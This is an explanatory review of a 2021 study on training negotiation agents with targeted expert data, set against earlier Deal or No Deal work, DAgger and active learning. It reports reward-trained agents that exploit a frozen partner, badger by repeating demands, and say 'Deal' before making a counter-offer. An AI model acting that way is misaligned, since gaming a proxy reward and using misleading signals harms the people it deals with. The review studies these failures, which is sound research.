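# Targeted data acquisition for negotiation agents: the 2021 study by Kwon and colleagues and its bearing on drift

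## The negotiation game and how reinforcement learning goes wrong in it

Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, trained computer agents to bargain by rewarding them for high scores. As training went on, the researchers kept adding example responses to the agents' more unfamiliar moves. These responses came from a model standing in for a human expert, and people took part only in the evaluation. The agents exchanged structured moves, such as a proposed split of the items, instead of sentences. They balanced self-interest and compromise better than agents trained with standard methods.

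The study takes its game, data and basic training method from a 2017 project at Facebook, and its structured moves from a 2018 project at Stanford. Both groups had found that an agent rewarded for its own score learns to bargain in ways that people will not accept.

### The rules and the data

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues had two players divide a pool of five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Both players see the pool, but each has a private list of what every item is worth. They exchange messages, and then each separately records the split they think they have agreed on. If the records match, each player scores the value of the items they receive. Both score zero if the records conflict or if the players give up, which the rules allow after ten turns.

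The values are random, but the whole pool is always worth 10 points to each player, every item has value to at least one of them, and some items have value to both. The players therefore cannot both score 10, though they can often both do well.

In one of the dialogues that Lewis and colleagues printed, two players divided a book, a hat and three balls. The first player valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the balls at nothing; the second valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. The first player took the book and the hat for 10 points, and the second took the balls for 6. That deal is Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither player can gain without the other losing. If the first player had instead taken the book and one ball, the scores would have been 6 and 5, and the deal would not have been Pareto-optimal, because giving up the ball would have raised the second player's score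 to 7 without lowering the first player's. A Pareto-optimal deal wastes no points, but it can still be unfair. Giving the second player everything would also be Pareto-optimal, because that player values every item and would lose points by giving any of them up. This matters because Kwon and colleagues treat the share of Pareto-optimal deals as a sign of compromise.

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues between people, covering 2,236 scenarios (a scenario is one pool with its two sets of values). The players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who earned 15 cents a dialogue and another 5 cents for a maximum score. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns, with 7.6 words per turn. Players reached agreement in 80.1% of them and scored 6.0 on average, and 76.9% of the deals were Pareto-optimal.

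### Imitation first, then reward

The 2017 method began with supervised learning, which trains a model to imitate recorded examples. Lewis and colleagues trained a small recurrent neural network to predict the next word of a human dialogue from the player's item values and the conversation so far. It also learned to predict the final split. The agent wrote fluent English but conceded too much, averaging 4.7 points against people, who averaged 5.8.

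Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to the reward its actions bring. For this stage the researchers made two copies of the imitation model and had them negotiate with each other, updating only one. Kwon and colleagues, who kept the arrangement as a baseline, call the learning agent Alice and its partner Bob. The algorithm was REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. After each negotiation it makes Alice's words more probable if the score was above average and less probable if it was below. The credit or blame attached to the word at position t is

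R(xₜ) = γ^(T − t) × (r − μ)

where r is Alice's score, μ is the running average of earlier scores, T is the length of the dialogue and γ is a discount factor, which Lewis and colleagues set at 0.95. Suppose Alice scores 8 when the average is 6. The last word of the dialogue receives a credit of 2, and a word ten places earlier receives about 1.2. If the talks collapse, the last word receives −6. The formula has no term for readable English, and none for what a human partner would tolerate. Kwon and colleagues used the same formula, applied to structured moves instead of words.

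Lewis and colleagues knew that this left the language unprotected, so they added two safeguards. After every four reinforcement updates, they made one supervised update on the human dialogues to keep Alice's wording closer to that of people. They also kept Bob fixed, because updating both agents "led to divergence from human language", they reported, though they gave no measurement of the divergence. Facebook's *Deal or no deal: training AI bots to negotiate*, a post for general readers, says the agents developed their own language for negotiating. Such a language was of no use to the project. One researcher told the magazine Pacific Standard, for *Art(ificial Mastery) of the Deal*, that the aim was to build bots that could negotiate with people.

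### Two meanings of self-play

Lewis and colleagues called this stage "self play", and the label has caused confusion. The term usually means that an agent plays copies or past versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) use it this way in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) use a single network for both roles in *SPIRAL*. Bob never improved in the 2017 recipe, so "fixed-partner reinforcement learning" is a more accurate name for it. The term is also used loosely well beyond negotiation. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of a family of planning methods, found "self-play" used in several senses and suggested that this might be because the term has no accepted definition.

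When Alice and Bob both learn, they can shift the meaning of a word together without losing reward, because the reward depends only on whether they understand each other. Freezing Bob prevents this, since Alice's messages then have to work on a model of human speech. But Alice can then exploit any habit of Bob's that real people don't share. Liu and colleagues say that training against a fixed opponent typically leads an agent to exploit the opponent's static strategy.

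But joint learning does not always end in a private code. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained GPT-3.5, a far larger model that already wrote good English, on Deal or No Deal. In each round, they had it play 500 games against itself and then fine-tuned it on the dialogues with above-average scores, so both sides changed together. Under the original scoring rule, its average score against people rose from 0.8 to 4.9.

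Researchers still use fixed partners, though. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, train language models as sellers against frozen GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini buyers. The sellers have no human dialogues to imitate and no separate layer for strategy.

### What the reward did in 2017

Lewis and colleagues tested their agents against the imitation model and against people. They also tried a planning step called a rollout, in which the agent drafts ten possible replies, simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sends the reply with the highest expected score. In the table below, the agent's own score comes first in each pair, and a failed negotiation counts as zero.

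| Agent | Score against imitation model | Agreement | Score against people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

As the researchers optimized harder, the agent reached agreement more often with the imitation model and less often with people. Reinforcement learning alone turned a near-tie with the imitation model into a win of 7.1 to 4.2, but against people the agent's average score fell from 4.7 to 4.3. The drop came from negotiations that failed, since its average in those that ended in agreement rose slightly, from 6.2 to 6.4. Its advantage (its average score minus its human partners') still improved, from −1.1 to −0.7, because its partners' average fell by 0.8 points while its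 own fell by 0.4. In negotiations that ended in agreement, its advantage also improved, from −1.4 to −1.1.

Lewis and colleagues traced the failures to their reward-trained agents' tendency to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. This worked better on the imitation model than on people, who often preferred zero points to giving in to a partner who would not compromise. The imitation model was trained on ordinary human bargaining, which contained few examples of that response.

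The evidence that reinforcement learning damaged the language was much weaker. Lewis and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a given text. On human messages from the test set, it rose from 5.47 for the imitation model to 5.86 after reinforcement learning. A perplexity of 5.47 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing between five or six equally likely words. But when the models ranked 2,083 human messages by how well each fitted the conversation, the average position of the true one improved slightly after reinforcement learning, from 521.8 to 517.6. The researchers cautioned that the rise in perplexity might reflect different strategic choices about what to say rather than worse language. They also read the new sentences their model had produced and found the overwhelming majority fluent.

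### Separating strategy from wording

That caution points to two kinds of change that readers cannot distinguish from a single number. One is language drift, in which a model's wording, or what its words mean, moves away from human language during training for reward. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, argued that drift should be expected whenever the reward is non-linguistic, and cited the 2017 negotiators as an example. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, apply the term to the odd and sometimes illegible reasoning that today's language models write before they answer.

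Strategy drift is the movement of an agent's bargaining behaviour away from what people do or accept. An agent that demands all the hats six times in perfect English has drifted in strategy but not in language. Some cases are hard to classify as either. The 2017 agent with rollouts would open a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counter-offer, which its human partners found frustrating. Each sentence was good English, but "Deal" no longer signalled agreement. This comes close to what *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) calls pragmatic drift, a gap between the interpretation a speaker assumes and the one a person makes.

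*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) separates the choice of strategy from the wording of messages. A parser uses hand-written rules to turn each incoming message into a dialogue act, a short code for the move it makes, so that "I am willing to pay $15" becomes propose(price=15). A manager, which is a neural network, chooses the next act from the sequence of acts so far. A generator then finds a sentence from the human dialogues that made the same kind of move in a similar context, and fills in the new numbers. Reinforcement learning changes only the manager, so it can't corrupt the grammar of the sentences, which people wrote.

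He and colleagues compared this system with one that worked directly in words. They trained both by imitation, then by reinforcement learning against a frozen partner, and recruited Mechanical Turk workers to negotiate with the results. Afterwards each worker rated from 1 to 5 whether the partner had shown "reasonable human behavior". These are the figures for Deal or No Deal when the reward was the agent's own score:

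| Agent | Human-likeness | Score against people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.6 | 5.5 to 5.3 | 78% |
| Words, imitation | 3.8 | 4.7 to 5.0 | 70% |
| Words, reinforcement learning | 1.7 | 2.9 to 1.8 | 33% |
| Dialogue acts, imitation | 3.2 | 5.2 to 5.0 | 67% |
| Dialogue acts, reinforcement learning | 2.8 | 3.3 to 2.3 | 38% |

Optimizing over words cut the human-likeness rating from 3.8 to 1.7, while optimizing over dialogue acts lowered it from 3.2 to 2.8. The word-based agent had settled on an offer and repeated a sentence such as "i need the ball" until the conversation ended; it had not invented a language. In a second game, which He and colleagues built from Craigslist advertisements, three sentences made up 81.6% of everything the equivalent agent wrote.

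The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2017 method. He and colleagues left out the supervised updates that Lewis and colleagues had mixed into training, so that the two systems would be comparable. The rating of 1.7 therefore applies to a word-based agent trained without that safeguard. The rating is also coarse, because "reasonable human behavior" covers an agent's conduct as well as its wording.

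The agreement rate fell by about half or more in both systems, to 33% with words and 38% with dialogue acts. In the Craigslist game, the dialogue-act agent did worse than the word-based one, at 22% against 31%. Dialogue acts limited language drift but barely reduced strategy drift. He and colleagues blamed the frozen partner, as Lewis and colleagues had. Their imitation model often agreed after a few turns of insistence, so the manager learned to insist, which annoyed people. A reward of −1 for a failed negotiation did not prevent this, probably because negotiations with such a partner rarely failed.

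The choice of reward also mattered. When He and colleagues rewarded equal outcomes instead of the agent's own score, agreement on Deal or No Deal stayed at 79% with words and 77% with dialogue acts. Giving the imitation-trained manager a hand-written rule for making small concessions led to 72% agreement and a human-likeness rating of 4.2, the best of any system they tested on the game. Reinforcement learning against a frozen partner therefore did not always produce a bully, though it did in both games when the agent was rewarded only for its own score.

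Kwon and colleagues adopted dialogue acts three years later, partly to avoid degenerate language, and cut the list to five: propose, insist, agree, disagree and end. The agents were still stubborn. In one negotiation from their appendix, an Alice trained by reinforcement learning repeatedly demanded every item in the pool, even though its partner's first counter-offer would have given it 5 points, and both sides finished with zero. Kwon and colleagues call this badgering. They argue that Bob, a partner trained once on a fixed set of human dialogues, cannot discourage the move because those dialogues seldom contain it and Bob has no good response. They decided to keep Bob learning too, from examples of how to respond.

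## How targeted data acquisition works

A good partner would reject Alice's unfair demands and accept offers that served both sides, so Alice would lose points for the former and gain points for the latter. A frozen Bob doesn't reliably do either when Alice makes unfamiliar moves, and Kwon and colleagues attribute Alice's bad habits to this lack of feedback. If Bob gives in after Alice has made the same demand five times, the reward can make all five repetitions more likely.

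The dialogues have flaws too. Crowdworkers can save time by settling for short, easy negotiations, and anonymous players who meet only once may not bargain as people do in lasting relationships. Mixed training, which adds supervised updates on the dialogues as the 2017 researchers did, carries over these flaws. It keeps Alice's behavior close to the dialogues, but where they contain few disagreements, Alice can become too ready to compromise.

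### One round of the loop

Kwon and colleagues call their alternative targeted data acquisition. In their conference slides, one round runs as follows:

1. Alice negotiates with Bob and learns from its own score, as in fixed-partner reinforcement learning.
2. Bob's model assigns a probability to every move Alice made. The least probable move determines the negotiation's novelty score.
3. The program ranks the negotiations and selects the 500 with the lowest scores, which are the most novel.
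4. In each of these, the expert takes over Bob's side from the flagged turn. It receives Bob's private values and the dialogue so far, then bargains with Alice to the end.
5. The completed negotiations join the dataset, and Bob trains again on the enlarged set.
6. Alice continues reinforcement learning against the updated Bob.

Kwon and colleagues used 4,086 training negotiations, so the expert stepped into about 12% of them. The number 4,086 probably comes from a list of scenarios that accompanies the 2017 dataset. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Deal or No Deal Negotiator* shows 8,172 self-play entries, enough for 4,086 negotiations with two players each.

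Bob's retraining is ordinary imitation. The model adjusts its parameters θ to reduce this loss:

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(xₜ | x₀:ₜ₋₁, c) − α Σ log p_θ(oⱼ | x₀:ₜ₋₁, c)

The first sum runs over the moves xₜ in the recorded negotiations, and it grows when the model gives a low probability to a move that a player made. The second does the same for the final allocation oⱼ of each item. The model makes both predictions from the earlier moves, x₀:ₜ₋₁, and from c, which holds the item counts and one player's private values. The number α sets the weight of the second sum.

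If the expert ends the talks when Alice keeps demanding everything, Bob becomes more likely to do the same after retraining. Alice scores zero when he does, and reinforcement learning makes her less likely to repeat the demand. If the expert accepts an unusual offer that suits both sides, Bob becomes more likely to accept it, and Alice has a reason to make it again.

In the new method Bob can change, which removes the safeguard of a frozen partner. But Bob learns by imitating the expert, never from reward, so the agents have less opportunity to develop a private code that raises their scores.

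The paper gives an address for its code in the repository novel_negotiation. That repository is not in Code Maven's *Stanford-ILIAD*, which lists the laboratory's 52 public repositories and has entries up to October 2024.

### The novelty score

For a negotiation numbered n, Kwon and colleagues define the score as

sₙ = min log p_θ(xₜ | x₀:ₜ₋₁, c_A), taken over all xₜ in X_A

X_A is the set of moves Alice made in that negotiation, and xₜ is its move at turn t. As before, x₀:ₜ₋₁ is the sequence of moves before turn t. Alice's context, c_A, consists of the item counts and Alice's private values, and θ is the set of parameters of Bob's current model. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and falls as the probability shrinks, so a lower score means a more surprising move.

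While bargaining, Bob has access only to its own values. To score Alice's move, Bob's model receives Alice's values, c_A, and estimates how likely a player with those values would be to make that move. The same network can predict either player because every human dialogue supplied two training examples, one from each player's side.

Here is an invented example with three negotiations, in each of which Alice makes three moves. The scores use natural logarithms.

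| Negotiation | Probabilities of Alice's moves under Bob's model | Lowest | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.02, 0.30 | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| 3 | 0.12, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.10 | −2.30 |

In negotiation 2, Alice opens with an ordinary proposal, then demands every item twice. If the expert had time for only one negotiation, the rule would select this one. The expert would take over from Bob just after the first demand. It might disagree and propose a split, and Alice would respond according to its current training. The new ending would then go into the dataset.

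Because the score takes the minimum, one strange move is enough for a negotiation to be selected. An average over all three moves would have selected negotiation 3 instead, where every move was somewhat unusual (−2.11 against −1.94). The repeated demand in negotiation 2 has a probability of 0.30 because one demand may well make another more probable under the model. The score can therefore detect the start of badgering more easily than its continuation.

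The score also doesn't measure unfairness, because a generous offer that nobody in the dataset ever made could score as low as a greedy one. The expert has to distinguish between the two when replying.

Kwon and colleagues also report "novelty" when they evaluate their agents. It is one minus the average probability that the partner's model gives to Alice's moves. By that measure, negotiation 3 in the example is more novel than negotiation 2.

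### Active learning and the alternative rules

The central problem of active learning is choosing which examples an expert should annotate. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes a learner that picks unlabelled examples and sends them to an "oracle", such as a human annotator. Kwon and colleagues also call their expert an oracle. According to IEEE's *Active learning*, the learner most commonly ranks a large pool of examples, obtains labels for the top candidates, retrains and repeats.

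A program can learn more from the same number of labels if they are well chosen. In one of Settles's examples, a program had to tell newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey. With 30 new labels, it reached 81% accuracy when the labels were for the posts it classified with the least confidence, and 73% when the posts were chosen at random. Targeted data acquisition applies this idea to a pool that keeps changing, since Alice produces new negotiations as it learns. Each "label" is also larger than usual, because it is the rest of a negotiation.

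Kwon and colleagues compared their likelihood-based score with three other selection rules:

- **Entropy** favours points where Bob's model is most uncertain about the next move. The standard formula is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, summed over the possible moves, and it is highest when all of them are equally likely.
- **Margin** takes the difference between the probabilities of the two likeliest moves. A small difference means that the model can barely choose between them.
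- **Random** selection ignores the model's predictions. It provides a control, because any benefit that remains must come from having more expert data and not from choosing it well.

Entropy and margin depend only on what Bob's model predicted, whereas the likelihood score also depends on what Alice did. In another invented example, Bob's model gives three possible moves in one negotiation probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and Alice makes one of the unlikely moves. In a second negotiation, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and Alice makes the most likely move. The likelihood score selects the first negotiation (−3.00 against −0.92), while entropy (1.08 against 0.39) and margin (0.05 against 0.85) select the second.

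Settles warns that rules based on uncertainty can waste labels on outliers, examples so unlike the rest that learning about them hardly helps. The likelihood score is open to a similar objection. Alice sometimes makes odd moves just because it is exploring, and teaching Bob to answer a move that never recurs would do little good.

### The debt to DAgger

The other half of the method, having an expert respond to situations the agents themselves have reached, resembles an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) designed it, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, to fix a weakness of plain imitation. A learner that copies an expert sees only the situations the expert gets into, so one mistake can take it somewhere unfamiliar, where it makes more mistakes.

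If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over T steps. With an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, that is up to 4 mistakes. If early mistakes did not lead to later ones, the expected number would be 0.2.

One of their experiments used Super Mario Bros. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed Mario standing right against one. A program trained on them often got stuck there. More demonstrations of the same kind did not help because they also lacked that situation. Similarly, more examples of ordinary human bargaining might not teach Bob to handle a partner who keeps repeating one demand.

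DAgger lets the learner act, records the situations it reaches and asks the expert what to do in each. It adds the answers to all the earlier data, trains a new learner on the whole set and repeats. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes an expert that checks the learner's action and supplies a better one if it disagrees. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game, and after 15 rounds of training the driver never fell off the track. They also proved that the total loss from errors grows in proportion to the task length T instead of T² under certain conditions, including that the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes.

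Targeted data acquisition uses DAgger's loop, but while DAgger corrects the agent whose behaviour matters, Kwon and colleagues correct that agent's partner. The agent itself, Alice, goes on pursuing reward. Their expert answers only in the selected negotiations, and it plays each one to the end instead of labelling single moves. DAgger's mathematical guarantee applies to a learner that imitates an expert, so it doesn't cover Alice.

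### The expert was a model

The "expert oracle" in this study was a model that Kwon and colleagues trained by supervised learning on what they call a "high-quality dataset", as a proxy for people. Ideally they would have used a person, or a committee of people from varied backgrounds. These annotators would have needed to be able to communicate with their own interests in mind, but not to be diplomats or lawyers.

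Kwon and colleagues justified the substitute by precedent, since research on active learning and DAgger often simulates the expert. Ross and colleagues used a human expert for the kart game but a planning algorithm for Mario. That algorithm was nearly optimal because it could read the game's internal state and simulate the exact consequences of each action. The negotiating expert had learned by imitating examples and had no such advantage.

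This may conflict with the diagnosis. If the expert's examples, like Bob's, seldom contained badgering, they also seldom contained good answers to it. The expert could still have better habits than Bob, but its response to an extreme demand would be partly an extrapolation. A person who received the same demand for the sixth time might lose patience and leave, as people often did in the 2017 experiments.

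Kwon and colleagues did not collect training data from real annotators, but they argued that doing so would be practical. They estimated that 50 people working in parallel would need about 10 minutes to do 10 annotations each, which would supply the 500 annotations for one round with a little over eight hours of total labour. A minute per annotation is plausible for choosing structured moves, though it is not long for a negotiation that turns difficult.

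### How the new data reach Alice

In the main version, only Bob trains on the new negotiations. Alice still learns from its own score, and the expert influences it indirectly by changing which moves succeed. Kwon and colleagues also tried a direct variant, in which Alice also gets supervised training on the new negotiations. This variant resembles mixed training, except that the dataset keeps growing and includes responses to Alice's own unfamiliar moves.

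Direct and indirect training could affect drift differently. Direct training pulls Alice towards the recorded behaviour whether or not that behaviour gets her a good result. Indirect training lets her keep a move that no person would make, provided it still works on the updated Bob. How much indirect training could reduce drift therefore depends on how well Bob's replies match those of real people.

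In every version of the method, the agents exchanged only dialogue acts, not English sentences. A pool of one book, two hats and three balls can be divided in 24 ways. An agent can propose or insist on any of these divisions, or it can agree, disagree or end the talks, which gives it 51 possible moves. It cannot produce garbled English, but it can still use these moves misleadingly.

Kwon and colleagues noted that a separate system could turn the acts into sentences, but they did not add one. People who later bargained with the agents rated them in a survey on qualities such as fairness, effectiveness and novelty, but had no generated wording to rate.

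## What the experiments found

Kwon and colleagues first tested their method in simulation. They deliberately gave every agent a poor start by training it only on human dialogues in which fewer than half of the dialogue acts were unique, or at most three different acts in an eight-move dialogue. The expert had learned from the full dataset and was also the opponent in the final tests. The results cover 20 training runs that differ only in their random seeds.

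The narrow dataset contained many more agreements than the full one, which made agents that imitated it too agreeable. The filter also favours repetitive dialogues, which may have made these agents more prone to repetition. The filter can't be the whole cause of badgering, though, because the 2017 and 2018 agents badgered people after training on the full data.

### The simulated results

Supervised learning produced a passive agent with a low advantage and a high share of Pareto-optimal deals. Fixed-partner reinforcement learning produced the agent with the highest advantage, but that agent reached agreement least often and had the smallest share of Pareto-optimal deals. Mixed training stayed close to supervised learning, with a low advantage and high scores for Pareto-optimality and agreement. The new method kept a high advantage while doing better than reinforcement learning on Pareto-optimality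 and agreement, and its moves were the most novel.

In their abstract, Kwon and colleagues write that their agents reach higher-reward and more Pareto-optimal solutions than standard supervised and reinforcement learning. No single comparison in the simulation showed both gains. The new method beat supervised learning and mixed training on advantage, but not on Pareto-optimality or agreement. It beat reinforcement learning on Pareto-optimality and agreement, but not on advantage.

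Most of these results appear only as plots, but Kwon and colleagues print figures for two further measures of how well the players did together:

| Training method | Highest possible joint score | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted data acquisition | 4% | 5% |
| Fixed-partner reinforcement learning | 3% | 4% |
| Mixed training | 6% | 7% |
| Supervised learning | 7% | 8% |

The percentages are shares of negotiations, with margins of 0.2 or 0.3 points. A deal with the highest possible joint score is always Pareto-optimal, since any change that helped one player without hurting the other would raise the total. Many Pareto-optimal deals have lower totals, so reaching the highest joint score is a stricter test than Pareto-optimality. On both measures, the new method scored one point above the aggressive reinforcement learning agent and two or three points below the more compromising agents.

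Kwon and colleagues examined Bob to explain why Alice became more Pareto-optimal. For most of training, the updated Bob reached more Pareto-optimal deals than the frozen partner used in ordinary reinforcement learning, but the difference disappeared by the fourth of five training epochs. The expert's share of the new dialogues shrank over the same period. At first, Alice surprised Bob early in a negotiation, so the expert took over early and supplied many moves, but these surprises became rarer as Bob learned. The researchers suggest that Alice became more Pareto-optimal because Bob did, though the plots show only that the two changes occurred together.

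### One pool, three negotiations

Three negotiations in the paper's appendix, including the badgering one mentioned earlier, show how the agents differed. In all three, Alice and Bob had to divide one book, three hats and one ball, and the expert played Bob.

| Item | Number | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Hat | 3 | 1 each | 2 each |
| Ball | 1 | 4 | 1 |

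The Alice trained with the new method opened by asking for the book, one hat and the ball, which would have given it 8 points and Bob 4. Bob asked for the book and two hats instead. Alice then added a second hat to its demand, and Bob accepted, which gave Alice 9 points and Bob 2.

The Alice trained by reinforcement learning first insisted on the hats and the ball. Bob made the same counter-offer as before, worth 5 points to Alice and 7 to Bob. Alice then demanded the whole pool eight times, and Bob repeated the counter-offer each time. They finally recorded incompatible splits, and both scored zero.

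With mixed training, Alice asked for the book and the ball, and Bob agreed at once. Alice scored 7 and Bob 6.

Both completed deals are Pareto-optimal. In the 9–2 deal, Alice is one point short of the maximum and so can be missing only a single hat. Bob values that hat at 2 points and cannot get more unless Alice loses something. In the 7–6 deal, Alice is missing 3 points, which could be either the book or all three hats. Bob values the hats at 6 and the book at 3, so 6 is the most Bob can have while Alice keeps 7. If Alice had more than 7, Bob could have at most two hats, worth 4 points.

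The lopsided deal and the nearly even one therefore score the same on this measure, and a fairly even deal can fail it. In one of the published negotiations with people, the Alice trained with the new method scored 8 and the person scored 6. Kwon and colleagues present the deal as more equitable than those the other agents reached. But Alice kept a hat that was worth nothing to it and 2 points to the person, so the deal was not Pareto-optimal.

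The expert's behavior in the example is also puzzling. It turned down 4 points, then accepted 2 when Alice asked for more. When Alice badgered it, the expert neither conceded nor ended the talks, and repeated itself as often as Alice did. A single negotiation can't establish how the expert usually behaved, but a partner that responds this way would give Alice a reason to escalate.

### Negotiations with people

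Kwon and colleagues then recruited 101 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person passed a short quiz, played a practice round, and negotiated with the new agent, the expert and the agents from the other training methods, in random order. The negotiations used 390 test scenarios and three training seeds. Participants filled in a survey about the agent after each negotiation.

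The methods ranked much as they had in simulation. The new method had a higher advantage than mixed training and produced more Pareto-optimal deals than reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning agent gained points by negotiating aggressively but lost points because it reached agreement less often.

On average, though, people outscored every agent, including the expert. Kwon and colleagues attribute most of the negative advantages to the narrow starting data. Because the expert had learned from the full dataset but still scored lower, they infer that people are more aggressive than the dataset reflects.

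Imperfect imitation is another possible explanation. The training examples come from both sides of each dialogue, so their average advantage is zero, and a perfect imitator facing similar people should roughly break even. The 2017 imitation model trailed its human partners by 1.1 points, even though those partners came from the same marketplace as the people in its training data. The expert may have had the same weakness.

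The published survey ratings cover agents trained with the new method, with reinforcement learning and with mixed training. Participants rated the new-method and mixed-training agents as the fairest and most effective, and were most willing to let them negotiate on their behalf in a similar situation. They found the new-method agent the easiest to negotiate with and the most of a pushover. They gave the mixed-training agent the highest rating for expertise.

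These impressions did not match the scores. Participants considered the new agent more of a pushover than the mixed-training agent, although the new agent had the higher advantage. They also judged the reinforcement-learning agent less effective than either, despite its higher advantage. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the answers were inconsistent and call for more reliable ways to evaluate interactive agents. Haste may have contributed to the inconsistency, since each participant spent only 6 to 10 minutes on the whole study.

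The novelty ratings diverged even more, with participants finding the new method the least novel of the three and the model's measure ranking it the most novel. The model's measure compares Alice's moves with the training data, while participants compare them with what they expect of a negotiator. A firm but reasonable counter-offer could be rare in the training data but ordinary to a person. High novelty on the model's measure is therefore not evidence that an agent has become strange to people or discovered a strategy they would find new.

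### Could a simpler method do the same?

Kwon and colleagues tested whether mixed training had failed only because they chose the wrong balance between reward and imitation. They varied how often they inserted a supervised update, from after every reinforcement update to once after 4,085 of them. The new method achieved a higher advantage than almost all of these versions. Some versions reached more Pareto-optimal deals, but their advantages were poor. This is good evidence that the new method did more than strike a good balance between imitation and reinforcement learning.

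They also tried rewarding Pareto-optimality directly. The credit for a move at turn t became

R(xₜ) = γ^(T − t) × ((r + p) − μ)

where p is 1 if the final deal is Pareto-optimal and 0 otherwise. The other symbols have the same meaning as in the original reward. Since r can be as high as 10, a bonus of 1 is small, so a second version divided r by 10. In that version, a Pareto-optimal deal that gave Alice nothing would earn as much as a wasteful one that gave it all 10 points.

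Both versions raised the agreement rate but lowered the share of Pareto-optimal deals. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the bonus was too sparse, since a yes-or-no signal at the end of a negotiation gives the agent little guidance. They concede that more careful tuning might work.

Later work by two of the same researchers weakens the case against designing rewards. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), Kwon, Xie and colleagues had GPT-3 judge from three examples whether Alice had bargained in a chosen style. They used its yes-or-no answer as her reward, while Bob's policy stayed fixed. Agents rewarded for a competitive style outscored Bob by 2.92 points on average and reached agreement 88% of the time. Agents rewarded for being push-overs trailed him by 2.95 points and always reached agreement.

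A third style, "versatile", required Alice never to make the same proposal twice. Versatile agents finished 0.17 points ahead of Bob and agreed in 98% of negotiations, and 99% of their moves within a negotiation were unique. A yes-or-no reward can therefore work in this game, and can suppress repetition without changing the partner. Pareto-optimality may be harder to discover by trial and error than a bargaining style. These scores come from games against a model. In a pilot study, ten people rated finished negotiations for style but did not bargain with the agents.

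When Kwon and colleagues also trained Alice directly on the expert's negotiations, it became more compromising. Its advantage fell, and more of its deals were Pareto-optimal. Its advantage was still higher than with mixed training, and more of its deals were Pareto-optimal than with reinforcement learning.

The most extreme test removed the starting dialogues, so the agents began with random parameters. With ordinary reinforcement learning, they barely improved. Alice made proposals that were bad for itself, Bob readily accepted them, and Alice's advantage stayed negative. With the new method, Alice learned to make more advantageous proposals, and its dialogues averaged 12 turns instead of 5.9. Kwon and colleagues describe this as learning with no data, but the expert had learned from the full human dataset, and Alice and Bob received that information through the expert's responses.

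### Does it help to choose the examples?

Kwon and colleagues also used the random start to compare their selection rules, with 10 seeds. Selecting by novelty score produced a higher advantage and more novel moves than selecting by entropy, by margin or at random. Every rule used the same amount of expert data, so the amount did not cause the difference.

The result reversed when the agents began with better data, and random selection performed better than the novelty score. This happened with both of the less restrictive datasets that Kwon and colleagues built, which raised the limit on unique acts from 50% to 65% in one and 78% in the other.

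Their explanation is that Alice's unusual moves are less likely to lead to Pareto-optimal deals once the agents resemble the expert. As evidence, they report that the average advantage in the dialogues the expert annotated during the first epoch was −2.24 with the narrowest dataset, −1.12 with the 65% dataset and −0.94 with the 78% dataset. These figures give the explanation little support, because advantage measures the gap between the players' scores, and the worked example showed that a deal can have a large gap and still be Pareto-optimal.

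*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested active learning on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, a wide range of selection rules failed to outperform random choice. The rules tended to pick groups of questions that the models could not learn to answer, such as those that required reading text in the picture or outside knowledge. Removing these questions from the pool made active learning more efficient. Kwon and colleagues, who included Karamcheti, did not test whether the novelty score has the same weakness.

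*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested language models of up to 7 billion parameters, trained on judgments about which of two responses was better. It compared random pairs of responses with pairs chosen by a rule based partly on the model's uncertainty. The rule did little or nothing to increase how often judges preferred the trained model's answers, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

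The selection rule did help in one case. When Oh and colleagues trained the small model Gemma-2B to be harmless, random selection sometimes caused its general abilities to collapse. Its average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.55 percentage points with one judge and 12.35 with another, though results varied greatly between runs. With the selection rule, accuracy hardly changed. Their rule and task differ from those in the negotiation study, but both studies found the clearest benefit where random selection left a weak model performing badly, and neither supports targeting as a general improvement on random selection.

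### Unequal data and a shared judge

In the main comparison, all the methods began with the narrow dataset, but only the new method could consult an expert trained on the full one. If each of the five epochs included one round of annotation, the expert completed as many as 2,500 negotiations. Better results could therefore come from this extra information rather than from how the method used it.

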